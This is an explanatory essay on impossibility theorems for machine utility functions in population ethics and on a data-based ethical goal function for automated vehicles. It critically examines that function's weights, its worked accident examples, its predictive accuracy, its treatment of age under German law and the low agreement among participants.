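Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have a utility function. The argument comes from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations that differ in size or in who belongs to them.

Suppose population A has 10 billion people with a welfare of 90 each, and population Z has 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 0.1 each. A function that adds up welfare gives A a total of 900 billion and Z a total of 1,000 billion, so it ranks Z higher. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

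A function that averages welfare ranks A higher, but it gives the wrong answer in other cases. Adding 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 to population A would lower the average to 85. Adding a million tortured people with a welfare of −100 would lower it only to about 89.98, so the function would rank adding the tortured people higher.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that every complete and consistent ranking of populations leads to at least one of six conclusions of this sort. The proof describes a series of populations in which, according to common moral intuitions, each is better than the next and the last is better than the first. A utility function gives each population a number, and numbers can't keep falling and return to where they began, so the function must violate at least one of the intuitions.

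Eckersley sees this as a practical problem for weapons, software that assesses offenders and systems that allocate medical care, because they all trade some people's lives or welfare against others'. He proposes machines with uncertain objectives, which could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or give a probability that one outcome is better than the other. This spreads the problem out but doesn't remove it. Eckersley proves that if a machine gives probabilities for a circle of four judgements, at least one of them must have at least a one in four chance of being violated.

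Aliman and Kester reply that the theorems don't apply to functions that depend on the mental states of the people doing the ranking. They imagine a present-day population, Z₀, that is as large and as badly off as Z. Its members might see a policy leading to the small, happy population A as the repugnant one, because most of them would have to die out or be killed. Whether A is better than Z then depends on the population people start from, so there is no single ranking of populations to which the theorems could apply.

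The starting point matters, but fixing it doesn't avoid the theorem. Suppose Anna scores every population that today's world could reach by peaceful means. The judge and the starting point are fixed, so her scores rank the populations, and if their range is wide enough, Arrhenius's theorem applies to her ranking. She can give Z a low score because it repels her, but then she has to give up another of the intuitions. Eckersley anticipated this when he discussed functions learned from human feedback. If the output is a complete ranking, the problem remains, and the same conflict appears in people's own choices between pairs of outcomes.

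Aliman and Kester could answer that Anna may not hold all of these intuitions, and that a descriptive function only has to reflect the ones she does hold. That may be enough for one person. But Bram may give up a different intuition, and adding their scores produces a single ranking for the whole society, so the theorem applies again. This ranking takes a side in a dispute where Eckersley finds so little agreement that he thinks it would be irresponsible for a machine to do so.

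The sum also has to include some people's scores and leave out others'. Future people can't submit weights, although the choice between A and Z determines which of them will exist. Eckersley warns that pooling the preferences of existing people could lead to a "dictatorship of the present". The Z₀ example has this problem too, because Z₀'s members get their way by being alive when preferences are collected.

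Aliman and Kester's procedure also faces the voting problem. Eckersley sets aside Arrow's theorem, a result about the impossibility of a satisfactory voting system, partly because a machine may not need to give people a reason to vote honestly. Carla's exaggerated weight showed that Aliman and Kester's procedure must give people such a reason.

In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester moved closer to Eckersley's position. They accept functions that leave some outcomes unranked if the machine asks a person to decide. They object only to letting the machine resolve moral uncertainty alone, which they compare to throwing crooked dice. They also accept weighted sums of several ethical theories to get around the theorems, although Eckersley had argued that the theorems still apply to such combinations.

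When a machine can't rank its options, a person can decide if there is time, as when a hospital is planning next year's budget, but not when a car has half a second to brake. Eckersley lists other responses, such as doing nothing, choosing at random or treating all the options as equally good, and concedes that none is ideal.

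## What happened when researchers measured one for automated vehicles?

In December 2025, Gros and colleagues published what they describe as the first ethical goal function for automated vehicles with weights estimated from data. The data came from 89 people, most of them students at a Dutch university, who chose between the outcomes of unavoidable accidents. The lead author, Chloe Gros, did the research for a doctorate at Utrecht University.

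### Choosing what to measure

The project began with a design for road vehicles in which Gros (2024) and the same three co-authors used the 2019 split between neural networks for perception and an explicit planner. The paper contrasts this hybrid with the approach of the self-driving company Wayve, whose system learns to drive directly from raw sensor data such as camera images and has no explicit ethical goal function.

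The researchers then had to decide which features the function should score. A much larger online survey, the Moral Machine, published in 2018, had already gathered roughly 40 million answers to moral questions about self-driving cars, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). But Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, object that its answers don't reveal people's reasons. People who spare a child may think that the child is less able to jump out of the way, or that a child has had less of life than an adult. Designers need to know which, because only the first is also a reason to spare an adult in a wheelchair.

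They took their list of attributes from medical ethics, where doctors have long had to decide who gets a scarce treatment. They then asked 100 people on campus to rate the relevance of each attribute from 1 to 5 in a series of traffic scenarios. In the critical scenarios somebody was likely to be hurt, for example because the brakes had failed in front of two pedestrians, while in the non-critical ones the car was driving normally. Physical harm got the highest average rating in both. Damage to the car averaged 2.01 in critical scenarios and 3.80 in non-critical ones, and the legality of the car's action averaged 2.42 and 3.07, so the researchers concluded that the weights may need to change with the stakes.

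For the December experiment, the researchers kept five attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's moral responsibility for the danger, the victim's age and the legality of the car's action. They added environmental harm, which participants had suggested. According to the article, the first five had consistently ranked as most relevant. But in the earlier ratings, the victim's vulnerability came third in both kinds of scenario, ahead of responsibility, age and legality. The function therefore has no term for whether a pedestrian can get out of the way. It also has no term for the number of victims, so it can't distinguish one death from five.

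The way researchers present a scenario also affects the answers. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed schematic drawings to 103 people and 3D animations of the same scenarios to another 101. In critical scenarios, the pedestrian's responsibility received an average rating of 3.55 from animation viewers and 3.12 from those who saw drawings. In non-critical scenarios, animation viewers cared less about damage to the car (3.11 against 3.81). It isn't clear what caused these differences, because the two groups took part about a year apart and the animations differed from the drawings in colour and depth as well as movement. The December experiment used only text because six attributes are hard to show at once in a picture. Some participants said they would have been more confident if they could have seen the situation.

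### Twenty-four dilemmas

Each participant answered 24 dilemmas from a pool of 30 (12 critical and 18 non-critical). Each dilemma described two possible actions by the car, and the participant could pick either one or have the car take no action. Each attribute had four levels. The levels of physical harm, for instance, were none, minor injury, severe injury and death, and the legality of the car's action ranged from fully legal to a severe violation such as running a red light.

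Gros and colleagues removed two people who failed the attention checks, which left 87 participants and 2,088 choices. Four in five participants were between 18 and 24, and only 8% mainly travelled by car.

In critical dilemmas, both actions led to a severe injury or a death, and in non-critical dilemmas, both led to a minor injury or no harm. The researchers did not set a minor injury against a severe one because they expected participants to always avoid the severe harm and ignore everything else. They wrote this priority into the function as a fixed rule instead. The car first picks the action in the lower harm group, and it uses the weights only if both actions are in the same group.

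The rule is plausible, and every participant said that physical harm should always count. But the main experiment didn't test it, because no participant had to choose between the groups. The researchers based the rule on a pilot study with ten people.

None of the six attributes is a probability, but a real car would have to compare, say, a certain bruise with a 1% chance of a broken spine. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must also set the thresholds at which a situation counts as critical, and that a car may misjudge cases near them. Setting those thresholds would be partly an ethical decision, like choosing between averages and worst cases.

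### From choices to weights

The researchers used a multinomial logit model, a standard tool for studying choices. It gives each level of each attribute a weight and adds up each option's weights to get its score. The higher an option scores compared with its rivals, the more likely people are to choose it. A computer searches for the weights that make the participants' actual choices most probable. If two options have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. If one leads by 1 point, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring option 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a 2-point lead.

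Critical and non-critical dilemmas had separate models. These are the main weights:

| Attribute | Level | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | No harm | – | 1.09 |
| | Minor injury | – | −0.03 |
| | Severe injury | 0.45 | – |
| | Death | −0.70 | – |
| Psychological harm | Moderate distress | −0.99 | −0.53 |
| | Severe trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Victim's responsibility | Fully responsible | 0 | −0.23 |
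| | Not responsible | −1.89 | −0.72 |
| Victim's age | 80 or over | 0 | −0.48 |
| | 20 to 49 | −1.77 | −0.63 |
| | Child | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| Car's action | Fully legal | 0 | 0.02 |
| | Minor infraction | −1.71 | −0.58 |
| | Severe violation | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal | 0 | −0.34 |
| | High | −0.60 | −1.00 |

Only the differences between weights within an attribute matter. The positive weight for a severe injury means only that participants preferred a severe injury to a death, by 1.15 points.

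The scale of a logit model depends on how consistently people chose, so comparing ratios within each column is safer than comparing the two columns directly. In critical dilemmas, hitting a blameless person instead of a fully responsible one counts against an option about as much as a severe traffic violation does, and in non-critical dilemmas it counts about half as much. This supports the researchers' conclusion that blame matters more when lives are at stake.

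### A death instead of a traffic violation

Suppose the car has two options, both of which hit somebody who ran into the road without looking. Under option A it commits a severe traffic violation and seriously injures a person of 35. Under option B it obeys the law and kills a person of 85. The critical weights give these scores, leaving out two nearly equal constants that the model adds to every first and second option:

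| Attribute | Option A | Weight | Option B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Severe injury | 0.45 | Death | −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | Moderate distress | −0.99 | Severe trauma | −1.54 |
| Victim's responsibility | Fully responsible | 0 | Fully responsible | 0 |
| Victim's age | 20 to 49 | −1.77 | 80 or over | 0 |
| Car's action | Severe violation | −1.87 | Fully legal | 0 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal | 0 | Minimal | 0 |
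| Total | | −4.18 | | −2.24 |

The function selects option B, the older person's death. The model predicts that about 87% of people would make the same choice. The rule about harm groups doesn't prevent this, because a severe injury and a death are in the same group. Without the weight for age, option B would still win narrowly, with a score of −2.24 against −2.41. The car would spare the older person's life only if the function left out both age and legality.

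In a simpler but even stranger case, two accidents differ in only two ways. In the first, the victim is severely injured and the car briefly enters a bus lane. In the second, the victim dies and the car stays in its own lane. The first scores −1.26 and the second −0.70, so the car lets the victim die to stay out of the bus lane.

The participants probably didn't want this, since only 13% said that legality should always count and 21% said that it should never count. The weights themselves are a more likely cause. Many of the estimates were strongly correlated, so an error in one tends to come with an error in another. The critical model had 13 pairs of estimates with a correlation above 0.8 in absolute value, and the non-critical model had 30.

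Gros and colleagues partly attributed these correlations to links in the participants' minds, for example between different degrees of lawbreaking. The small number of dilemmas is a simpler explanation. The 12 critical dilemmas supplied only 12 different comparisons between the two actions, from which the model had to estimate 14 differences between levels. The only other information came from the few people who chose neither action. The published weights can therefore be badly wrong for particular combinations, and nobody knows whether people facing the choice between the 35-year-old and the 85-year-old would choose the death.

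### How well did it predict people's choices?

Before testing their models, the researchers dropped or merged the most troublesome weights, which left about 14 parameters in each model. They then split the choices into five parts and predicted each part using models fitted to the other four. On average, the models correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between the two actions, with results ranging from 57.5% to 66.6% across the five parts. Guessing would get 50%. These figures apply to the reduced models, not the fuller ones that supplied the weights above.

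The researchers regard 63.8% as encouraging for such a simple model. No single function could score 100%, because participants disagreed. If they split 60 to 40 on a dilemma, a function can predict at most 60% of their answers to it. It would be more informative to compare the model with always predicting the majority's answer to each dilemma than with guessing, but the article doesn't give that score.

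The test also provides little evidence about unfamiliar situations, which are the main reason for having a goal function. The five parts were almost equal in size, with 417 or 418 choices each, which suggests that the researchers divided up the choices instead of the dilemmas. If so, the models had to predict new choices on dilemmas they had already been fitted to.

The article's other signs of quality are weaker than they look. It describes the fit of the fuller models as strong because they did much better than a model in which all three options are equally likely. But participants chose neither action only 3.4% of the time, and that alone accounts for more than half of the improvement. The article also treats switching between options in 56% of consecutive choices as a sign of careful engagement, although participants choosing at random between two options would switch about half the time.

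Participants also had doubts about the list of attributes. Only 19% said it fully covered the decision, while 48% said "maybe" and 33% said no. Some wanted the function to consider harm to the car's passengers, and others asked for more context, such as the weather. Gros and colleagues answer that the car would already account for context when estimating the attributes. That answer works for the weather, which affects how likely a crash is, but harm to passengers may need its own attribute.

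### Should age count?

Age clearly affected participants' choices. In critical dilemmas, hitting a person aged 20 to 49 instead of one over 80 lowered an option's score by 1.77 points, and hitting a child lowered it by 1.30. The estimates are too imprecise to show that participants valued the younger adult above the child. Yet many participants doubted that age was a fair basis for the decision. Only 10% said that it should always count, and some were unsure how to apply it consistently.

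Gros and colleagues describe this as a gap between people's stated principles and their choices, and note that German law forbids such a preference. According to the Library of Congress (2021), Germany's Autonomous Driving Act requires a car's accident avoidance system to give the highest priority to protecting human life. If injury to people is unavoidable, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age or sex. The rule follows the 2017 guidelines of a German ethics commission. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) who sat on the commission, explains in TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that cars may not weigh people this way because human dignity is inviolable.

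A function that copied the participants' choices would therefore be illegal in Germany. Gros and colleagues say in their study of attributes that the legislator makes the final decision on which attributes count, so a parliament could remove age whatever a survey found. This seems right, since people's own doubts suggest that their choices don't settle what they think the car should do.

However, setting the weight for age to zero may not be enough, because part of the preference for younger people could remain in the weight for trauma. Participants saw age together with the other attributes, and the estimates for a child victim and for severe trauma were strongly correlated in the non-critical model. It would be safer to rerun the experiment without telling participants the victims' ages.

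### What should a car do when people disagree?

The researchers measured agreement between participants with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 if people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they agree completely. Alpha was 0.29, below the usual minimums of 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for firm ones. Most of these participants were young people on one campus, although the researchers caution that people with similar backgrounds don't necessarily share moral values.

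Gros and colleagues reply that low agreement reflects legitimate differences in people's values, not a fault in the data. Democracies function despite such differences, and the researchers want designers to see where people agree and disagree and take this into account.

This is a good defence of the survey but a weaker one of the goal function, because a multinomial logit model produces one set of weights for everybody and so hides disagreement. If half the participants gave a victim's age a weight of −2 and the other half gave it no weight, the model would estimate a weight near −1, which describes neither half. For future studies, the researchers propose a mixed logit model, which would estimate how widely the weights vary between people. They also propose methods that could sort participants into groups with similar values and give each group its own goal function. Somebody would still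 have to decide which function goes into the car, and the researchers say their field has not yet worked out whose preferences should count when people disagree.

Some of the disagreement may reflect inconsistent answers rather than different values. A few participants admitted that they might answer the same dilemma differently a second time. The questionnaire repeated one dilemma to check for this, but the article doesn't report how often people changed their answer.

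The researchers' next step is to test the function in simulated traffic and show people what the car decides and why. This should quickly reveal whether the car would let someone die rather than enter a bus lane. If participants keep rejecting certain decisions, the researchers will revise the weights, let attributes interact or add new attributes, as part of the feedback loop. They also suggest repeating the experiment in other countries so that each has its own weights.

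*Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026), a dissertation that Kester helped supervise, includes the experiment as its seventh chapter. Only the conclusion follows, so the dissertation doesn't cover the planned simulations. Gros writes on a Utrecht University profile page, *Dr. C.N. (Chloé) Gros*, that ethical AI can't be reduced to "abstract rules or fixed utility functions", because moral norms vary between cultures and change over time.
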